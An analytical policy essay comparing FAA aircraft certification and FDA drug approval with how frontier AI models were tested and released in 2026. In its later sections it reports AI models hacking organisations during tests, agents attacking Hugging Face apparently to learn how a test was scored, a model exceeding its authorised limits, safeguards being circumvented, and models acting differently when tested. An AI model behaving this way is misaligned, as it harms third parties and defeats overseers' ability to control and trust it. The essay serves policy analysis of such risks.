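The FAA also chose to wait before grounding the plane despite 189 visible deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that visible victims always make regulators too cautious. If the 15 predicted crashes had been spread evenly over an assumed lifetime of 30 years, a six-month wait for a fix would have led to about 50 deaths on average, or fewer while the fleet was still small. Boeing and the airlines could say exactly how much a grounding would cost them, while nobody could identify in advance the people who would die without one.

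### What changed after the crashes

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. By then MCAS compared readings from both sensors and could no longer activate repeatedly, and pilots had to train in a simulator.

The next month, Congress addressed the 2012 and 2016 failures quite directly by changing the certification rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain safety findings.

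The 2020 law that reformed aircraft certification did not end the conflict of interest for Boeing employees who do safety work on the FAA's behalf. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made these employees more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs. The FAA has also started to delegate more to Boeing again. In 2019 it took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them. Commercial pressure has continued too. The law set a deadline after which new planes would need a modern cockpit alert system, but in 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

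### Lawsuits or rules in advance

If companies always paid for the harm they caused, they would have a good reason to run the right tests without a regulator. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue it successfully, and what each system costs to run. Liability is preferable in that companies often know more than regulators and courts have to act only when somebody has been hurt, but regulation is better when companies can avoid paying.

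A company's expected payment is roughly

q × s × (the smaller of H and A)

where q is the chance of an accident, s is the chance that victims can trace the harm to the company and win, H is the harm and A is what the company can pay.

The device start-up with $5 million in assets, for example, could expect to pay only $50,000 for an expected harm of $5 million. If victims had only a 50% chance of proving their case, perhaps because their injuries appeared 20 years later, its expected payment would fall to $25,000. The start-up would not choose to buy full insurance either, because most of the premium would cover damages it could never have paid.

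Regulators make a different mistake, because they often cannot tell which companies are most dangerous. Suppose two factories could each install a $4 million safeguard, which would prevent $10 million of harm at one and $2 million at the other. A regulator that knows only the average harm prevented, $6 million, will require it at both. If the owners had to pay for all the harm, only the more dangerous factory would install it, which is the best result. But if they expected to pay for only 30 percent, neither would install it, because even the more dangerous factory would save just $3 million.

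| | Cost of safeguards | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners pay for all the harm | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Regulator requires both safeguards | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |
| Owners pay for 30 percent of the harm | $0 | $12 million | $12 million |

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both usually works best. A regulator can set a minimum standard for every company, and the threat of lawsuits can push the most dangerous companies to do more.

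Philipson and Sun object that if the regulator already enforces a high enough standard, lawsuits make the product more expensive without making it safer. They cite an estimate that legal costs, at their peak, made up about 90 percent of the price of one combined childhood vaccine. High vaccine prices are especially harmful because unvaccinated people can infect others.

But this objection assumes that the regulator knows enough to set the right standard, and the 737 MAX met the FAA's rules. The case also weakens the argument for relying on liability alone, even though Boeing was rich and investigators could trace the crashes to its software. By January 2020 the crashes and the grounding had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, about 50 times the most it would have owed Southwest for simulator training. The prospect of such a loss should have been a powerful deterrent, but only to managers who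 recognised the danger. The chief engineer who approved the redesign later told investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had called the result catastrophic.

Protection from lawsuits is therefore easiest to justify for a company that has given the regulator everything it knows. A company that withheld a result like Boeing's simulator test should lose that protection, because the regulator could not judge the risk.

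## How frontier AI models were released in 2026

In 2026, American AI companies largely decided for themselves which tests a model had to pass, when it was ready and who could use it first. This was because they need no certificate to sell a model, whereas Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX until the FAA had certified it. Companies still held back or restricted several of their most capable models that year, sometimes to their own real disadvantage.

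### From trained model to public release

A frontier model begins with pretraining, a long stage in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Before any customer uses the model, the company's staff test it and often use it in their own work. They test how much it could help a criminal, for example to break into a computer network, and whether it follows its instructions.

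Some outsiders also test models before release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with, and that groups without such a relationship often can't get full access. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models, mainly for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

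Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says that by late November Anthropic had also brought evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture into the company with "employee-like access". Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks AI companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

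The company also builds safeguards around the model. It relies heavily on classifiers to prevent misuse. These programs look for dangerous requests and answers so that the company can block them. A model that is better at hacking than its predecessor needs better classifiers, even if nearly all its users are honest.

Managers then use the company's own policy to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. Its highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, roughly covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards for such models during development as well as at release. If the managers approve the model, they can offer it to everybody or start with selected customers.

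Companies rarely publish how long each step takes. METR's review of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, but it examined how fast the company was developing AI, not whether a particular model was safe to release. The release decisions described below include a few more figures, ranging from about two weeks to four months.

### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top-scoring model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

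With leads that short, a company that does extra testing alone can lose most of its time in front. Suppose it has finished a model that would lead for seven weeks. If it delays the release by six weeks for more tests while its rivals keep to their schedules, the model will lead for only one week.

The count of leaders understates how many models were released, because it leaves out every model that fails to take first place. A new leader may also be only slightly better than the old one, and a company can overtake its own model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That makes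 at least seven models from two companies in about eight weeks.

Customers also switch models quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* describes data from Vercel, which gives software developers access to many models. Use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. These developers can often switch by changing a setting, so other customers are probably slower. But among Vercel's customers, a model may lose half its users before anyone has had three months to study it.

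New models may soon arrive even faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to measure, and customers with messier work may see less improvement.

### Claude Mythos Preview

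In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software vulnerabilities on its own. The company did not release the model to the public but gave access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, who used it to find and fix software flaws before attackers could get hold of the model.

In this staged release, the Glasswing partners were making the later release safer by fixing flaws that somebody might otherwise have used Mythos to exploit. That purpose was unusual, because staged releases more often test the product itself, as when the first users of a new drug show whether it is safe for later users.

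Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, Tech Trenches reports. Four months is about two and a half times the median time a model stays in the lead, so the claim is plausible, although Amodei had an interest in making the sacrifice look large.

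The partners seem to have used the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. This is the best available sign that a delay in 2026 did some good, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws were found by Mythos or would have been discovered by attackers.

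An unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite the restricted release. As Hatheway points out, the decision to hold the model back depended on the judgement of a few executives, so another company with a similar model could have made the opposite choice.

### The US government's request in June

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already out when it was suspended in June. The same month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners before releasing it more widely. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

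OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, and the concern was how people could misuse a capable model.

During the preview, this worked much like approval regulation, except that officials approved customers instead of the model. It also relied on a government request, and no law forbade the sale. A company with good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government may find such a request hard to refuse, but it has no published standard to meet, and officials have no deadline for deciding. In terms of the development rule, this uncertainty can discourage investment even when the wait turns out to be short.

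### Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Argon

On 18 August OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face incident, which involved its own agents, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). The company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

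OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 3 September, 16 days after the August announcement, it began giving GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations. Over the following days, other paying customers were to get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking abilities.

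OpenAI restricted one dangerous ability and sold the rest of the model almost immediately. This makes little difference to most customers, since few of them want to hack anything. Security researchers outside the small group lose the most, because they could have used the full version to find and fix flaws. The arrangement also depends on the model still refusing when someone deliberately tries to get around its refusals.

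OpenAI had planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it halted the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

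OpenAI's GPT-6.1 is the clearest case in 2026 of test results stopping a planned release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was correct or a false rejection, because they have not used the model. Customers could keep using the existing Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI lost whatever GPT-6.1 would have earned beyond Astra's earnings.

Two days later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and at first restricted access to it, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The restriction did not visibly slow Google, which began its run of four Gemini 4 releases about two weeks later. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents.

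### What Anthropic delayed in November

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. On 30 November he published a second essay describing what Anthropic was doing about this. News reports disagreed about what the company had delayed. Johnson described a six-week delay to the public release of its latest model, while an Associated Press story carried by WPXI described a delay to training of at least six weeks.

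In an X post quoted by Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". This delay has been confused with a pause in releases because the essay mentions both, but the release pause has no fixed length. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two. The essay describes four kinds of delay in total.

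| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security work |
| General release of new frontier models | No fixed length | Its misuse classifiers reach a higher standard |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Not stated | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
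| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | Nothing further, and safety work is exempt |

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay.

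According to WPXI, Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But starting training six weeks late would delay Anthropic's release by less than six weeks if the extra security work would have held the model up later anyway.

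The share price doesn't help estimate the cost of the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have approved of the delay or thought it trivial. Tech Trenches points out that a major share index was adding the company at the close of trading that day, so some funds had to buy the stock whatever they thought of the essay.

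The same post raises the more serious problem that outsiders cannot check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to start. However, the company had told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic therefore probably did move the date, but that doesn't show that the extra weeks made the model safer.

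The 14-day wait drew the harshest criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI became uncontrollable after six more generations of models, the waits would postpone the disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumptions would mean a delay of 360 to 540 days. Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait without a legal requirement, but Häggström thinks it should, whatever its competitors do. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step.

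### What the law required in December 2026

A law can require a company to test its model or publish what it knows. It can also let a regulator stop the release, which is a much stronger power. The European Union's regulator has a version of this power, but only over models already on the market. The American rules in the table give regulators no similar power.

| Rule | Duty to test or disclose | Power to stop a release |
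|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | None, because the review is voluntary | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Promises that nobody can enforce | None |
| EU AI Act | Test, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Not before release, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn afterwards |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety policy and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents | None |
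| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety policy and report serious incidents | None |

In May, the Trump administration was considering an order to give federal agencies early access to new models. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences could hardly count as oversight, and that a working group including industry executives would not be independent. The order that followed in June left the review voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline it, though a company that takes part may learn about a danger its own staff missed.

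In the September accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised President Trump that they would maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police". An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but the accord does not let the auditor delay a model if those rules are weak.

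The EU's AI Act goes further by placing extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. A company doesn't need the Commission's permission to start selling a model, but if it breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

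The power to withdraw a model is less useful than the power to withdraw a drug if somebody can copy the model first. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also follow its published safety policy, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. But the company writes the policy, so the law mostly enforces whatever standard the company chose. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the California law and kept a separate safety policy of its own. A cautious company could make the legal document less demanding just to avoid being fined for an accidental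 violation.

New York's law will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Such reports could eventually help reveal problems with AI models after release, as reports of side effects do with drugs, but with the same risk that many incidents go unreported.

Companies can also face ordinary lawsuits over harm their models cause. Amodei argues that following safety rules should not protect an AI company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care, and that liability alone would not be enough. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, agrees on both points. (Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models, which would require a new law.)

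### Effects on the number of models and on safety

The restrictions of 2026 mostly changed when people could use a model and what they could do with it, and had little visible effect on the number of models. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model described above that a company finished, scheduled for release and then withheld without setting a new date. The leading companies continued to release new models every few weeks.

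Testing may still affect how many models are released, since nobody knows how many the companies would have released without it. Part of any effect will also come later, as it does with drugs. For example, a delay to pretraining in November 2026 can reduce the number of models released in 2027 but not in 2026.

It is even harder to say whether the restrictions made anyone safer. Many of the year's best-known incidents happened during tests, so restrictions on release could not have prevented them. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities, in two cases using credentials it had found in a public repository. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. More testing in environments that were just as poorly isolated would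 have created more chances for this kind of harm.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September what Gemini had done in May, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. If companies search their records more carefully in 2027, they may report more incidents even if their models behave better. The FDA's injury database had a similar problem when manufacturers' reports were added in 1996.

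Comparing restricted models with unrestricted ones would not help much either, because companies restrict the models they consider most dangerous. Even if those models later caused more harm than the others, the restrictions could still have prevented a lot of harm.

Mythos offers the best chance of measuring a benefit from delaying release. Researchers could list the flaws that Glasswing partners fixed before the public release and check how many of them attackers later tried to exploit. Each attempt would be an attack that the delay may have prevented. The researchers would have to allow for flaws that the partners would have fixed anyway, and for attackers who gave up on a flaw once they knew it was fixed.

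Researchers could learn little about catastrophes from any such study, because there have been too few models. If 17 leading models caused no catastrophe, and all were equally risky, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk from each would still be about 1 in 6. The true risk could be far lower. But each new leading model is more capable than the last, so even that limit may not apply to the next one.

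## Where the comparison with drugs and aircraft holds for AI

People who want the government to control the release of frontier models usually cite an agency that approves drugs or aircraft as a precedent. AI differs from both in ways that would weaken an approval system, and in a few that would make one easier to run.

### Who would test, and who could block a release

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants it to resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. TechCentral reports that the chief executives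 of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day.

A month earlier, Dario Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a system closer to the FAA's. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or withdraw it after release. Under Anthropic's proposed law, summarized in a document also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would test their own models and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the results. This is similar to the FDA's system, in which drug companies run their own trials.

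*Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint based on the FAA's process for certifying a new type of aircraft, would start much earlier. A developer would need permission before training a large model and have to forecast what the model could do. During training, the regulator would list its requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one.

| | Hassabis | Amodei and Anthropic | *Certified Safe* |
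|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The developer and independent evaluators | The developer, following a plan agreed with the regulator |
| What triggers the tests | High scores on a set of benchmarks | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, by a company with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | A plan to train with more than a set amount of computation |
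| How long it takes | Up to 30 days | No fixed period | From before training until after release |
| Who can block a model | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | The government | The regulator |

The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 December, would require independent tests before anyone used or deployed a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. In 2024 the institute recommended requiring developers to prove that a model was suitable for release, and letting auditors forbid the release. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October. If Congress copied the drug rules exactly, nobody could sell a frontier model without the regulator's explicit consent.

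A power to block is weaker than drug-style approval. Under Amodei's plan, the government has to find an unacceptable risk before it can stop a model, so a model can be released when the risk is unclear, whereas drug-style approval would keep it off the market. The Frontier Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, is weaker still. WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

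### What the comparison gets right

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that drug approval is workable because the regulator can identify the product and the company, knows which harms to look for, can see that tests are taking place, and can catch anyone who sells without permission.

Several of these conditions roughly hold for frontier AI. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and training uses so much computing power that data centre owners could detect it. *Certified Safe* notes that developers follow a fairly standard series of steps, which gives inspectors obvious points to intervene. AI companies also have a strong reason to stay on good terms with a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company behaves well partly because its future profits depend on later approvals, and AI companies would be seeking approval for another model within months.

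Tests of AI models would be much harder for a regulator to watch than drug trials. A drug trial involves hospitals, doctors and patients, and the FDA knows about it before it begins. A company can test a model on its own computers with no outside witness. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to get every study it asks for. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later.

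### What counts as the product

The FDA approves a particular molecule for particular uses. Every tablet is the same, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI developer, however, can change a model after release by training it further, connecting it to new tools or altering its safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can make a model more dangerous, and that evidence about one version may not apply to the next. For example, if a regulator approved GPT-6 Astra without specifying which safeguards it must have and which customers may use it, the approval would cover both the public version and the one with full hacking abilities, which carry very different risks.

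A 30-day review after every change would be impractical for software that changes so often. But if nobody retests the software, a company can make the same mistake as Boeing, which redesigned MCAS without a new failure analysis. A reasonable compromise would be to run quick automatic tests after each change, and to do a full review only if the model had gained a dangerous ability or lost a safeguard.

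Businesses that build their own products on somebody else's model can also change its risks, but they often know too little about the model to test it properly. Drug regulation has the same gap in principle, since doctors can prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, although doctors need a licence.

### Safety without proof of benefit

A company that wants to sell a blood pressure drug has to show that the drug lowers blood pressure. No similar test exists for an AI model used for tasks as different as writing software and answering legal questions. In 2023, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, asked Congress for an FDA-like regime that would balance risks and benefits, but there is no agreed way to measure the benefits.

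Hassabis, Amodei and the Future of Life Institute avoid the problem by proposing tests only for danger. Their plans resemble American drug law before the 1962 amendments, which added a requirement to prove effectiveness. Peltzman's estimates of what those amendments cost are therefore a poor guide to what these plans would cost.

Aviation is the better comparison here. The FAA certifies that an aircraft is safe to fly and lets airlines decide whether it is worth buying. But an aircraft that meets the FAA's standard is safe enough for nearly any airline, whereas a model that can find software flaws is valuable to a hospital's security team and dangerous if a criminal uses it. A regulator who considers only the danger could easily block a model that would have prevented more attacks than it caused.

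### Harms that nobody has counted

Drug reviewers know roughly which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often this happens, how severe it is and what it leads to. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms from AI, and they expect some harms that nobody has imagined. They consider this difference and the difficulty of enforcing the tests the two greatest obstacles to drug-style approval for AI.

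Companies look for unknown dangers in a model by hiring people to attack it (red-teaming). These people mostly try attacks they can think of, so they can miss others. Banking regulators had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The rule of three is also less reassuring when misuse is deliberate. Suppose testers send 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The rule implies that the model probably answers at most 3 in 10,000 such requests. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a patient taking a drug with that risk of harm would almost certainly be fine. But an attacker who uses a program to send 100,000 requests should expect about ten answers, and may need only one. The company's best defence is to notice the unusual number of requests and close the account.

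*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation, which has had two deaths since 2010 despite more than ten million flights a year, as evidence that certification works. That count excludes the 346 people who died in two crashes of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, because they were flying with foreign airlines. Aviation regulators can learn from millions of similar flights, but a new frontier model has no record for AI regulators to learn from.

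A regulator can still learn something useful without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Testers can find out within days whether a model can break into a well-defended network, and if it can, the regulator can demand stronger safeguards. But officials may treat any frightening result as grounds for a ban. Carpenter and Ezell warn against this and say that regulators should also consider how people would respond to the threat.

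Good behaviour in tests is currently weaker evidence for AI than a good trial result is for a drug, because a model may behave differently when it is tested. A molecule has the same chemistry in a trial as in a patient's home, but a model can respond to signs that somebody is testing it, and its training may have rewarded good behaviour in tests. Some test questions also end up in the training data, so a model may have seen them before. Hassabis wants the standards body to write its own secret tests and to look for signs of deception. Secret questions would stay out of the training data, but a model could still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings or test it in more realistic settings, and both methods looked promising but immature in 2024.

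### Outsiders and recalls

External harm, such as a criminal using a model to attack a power company, makes the case for regulating AI stronger than the case for regulating most drugs. It also makes one country's regulation less effective. A bad drug sold only in France doesn't harm an American who avoids it, but someone in any country can use a model to attack an American company.

Companies can withdraw some models much faster than drugs, because people still have tablets at home after a regulator recalls a painkiller. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls a few days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says they only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. TechCentral reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide overnight and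 restored them two weeks later.

This was possible because the models ran on computers under Anthropic's control. It would not work for a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since anyone can then copy them. Users can also remove the safeguards from such a model, so a regulator should judge it as if it had none.

The option value of waiting is therefore much higher for published weights than for hosted models. A company that can switch off its model could release it in stages after a short review and monitor it closely. Tests have to find the serious dangers before a developer publishes weights, because the weights can't be withdrawn afterwards. Hassabis would apply the same tests and 30-day period to both, which seems too lenient for published weights if the model is near the frontier.

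### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities attacked the company Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the incident led members of Congress to push for compulsory testing before deployment. But the attack happened during testing, so a rule about release would not have stopped it.

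The FDA can block human trials as well as sales, which people who call for an "FDA for AI" often overlook. The equivalent for AI would be a check on the test environment before a company runs a model with strong hacking abilities in it. An inspector could ask whether the model can reach the internet, who is watching it and how quickly someone can stop it.

Unreleased models are also more dangerous than unreleased drugs. A failed drug is of little use to a thief, but someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. *Certified Safe* recommends regulating from early development because of this risk and because companies can use a dangerous model internally without ever selling it. The Future of Life Institute's act would cover use as well as deployment. Hassabis's plan for this stage only encourages companies to keep good internal security and vet important staff.

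### Delay, large companies and China

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, calls the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that models would wait in long queues and that China would not accept the same limits (Fortune, 2026).

A delay to a general-purpose model would affect far more people than a delay to one drug. When a regulator holds up a treatment for high blood pressure, it affects patients with that condition, but holding up a model would deprive programmers, scientists and hospitals of whatever the model would have added to their work. It would also delay any products that would have come from that work.

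When a review delays a new model, users lose only the difference between that model and the best one they already have, which is often small. If a 30-day review did not discourage development, models would arrive at the same rate, each a month later. Fortune reports that Amodei concedes AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. If they start to deliver, users will lose more from each delay.

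Sacks is right to worry about queues. Anthropic and Google released at least seven models in about eight weeks in autumn 2026. If each had needed a 30-day review, reviewers would have had to handle almost four at a time for those two companies alone. A regulator with enough staff could manage that, and fees from AI companies could pay for the staff, as drug companies' fees do at the FDA.

Without pre-release testing, AI companies may still face government intervention. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately consider a fully hands-off approach untenable, after fears about hacking led them to improvise restrictions twice in one summer. Companies could plan around a published test with a time limit more easily than a sudden order, but the test would not necessarily replace such orders. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's plan would leave the government's export-control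 powers in place.

Approval rules can also protect large companies from competition. If compliance cost, hypothetically, $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank could go out of business. This is why Anthropic would exempt smaller developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that the rules would cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. A start-up would face the compliance costs only once it was training very large models and had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, by which point it could afford them.

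The exemption creates a gap in safety. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a company with modest revenue and research spending could train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and remain exempt, however dangerous the model was. Better methods are also reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit on computation will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Hassabis's benchmarks would catch a capable model from a small developer, but nobody knows the scores until training is over, and a developer could adjust a model to score just below the line. A rule triggered by either computation or ability would leave fewer gaps than a rule based on one alone, but it would cover some small companies.

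The objection about China is harder to answer. If American companies wait and Chinese companies do not, some customers will switch, and criminals will use whichever models they can get. Hassabis would apply his rules to every frontier model in the American market, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how to make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit to testing. The United States could stop them from selling hosted models to American businesses, but it could hardly stop people from downloading published weights. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access makes AI safer, and released his latest model openly.

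A 30-day review would reduce the American lead over Chinese developers less than it might seem. Amodei puts that lead at six to 12 months at most times, so the review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of it. This would happen once, not with each model, and the company could keep developing its next model during the review. Foreign rules may also become stricter. Carpenter and Ezell recall that Europe long had weaker drug standards than the United States and then moved towards the American ones. That took decades, however, and drug companies wanted access to the American market. Losing such access would matter less to an AI developer that gives its model away.

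An American rule would therefore be most useful while American companies are ahead, because it would cover the most capable models. If Chinese developers caught up and kept publishing their weights, the rule would protect people much less, and its cost to American companies would be harder to justify without an international agreement.

### Stricter rules for AI, faster approval for drugs

Amodei calls for stricter AI rules and faster drug approval in the same essay. He expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, with larger effects and fewer side effects, and fears they would overwhelm an approval system that takes seven to eight years. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, dosing studies and comparison groups.

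Amodei's two demands are consistent if another month of testing is worth more for an AI model than for a drug, which is plausible. A few more weeks of tests on a new model could reveal a danger to millions of people who don't use it, while customers keep using the old one. But the last months of an eight-year drug programme may add little to what researchers already know, while patients with no other treatment die. Even if Amodei got everything he wanted, drugs would probably still be tested for far longer than AI models.

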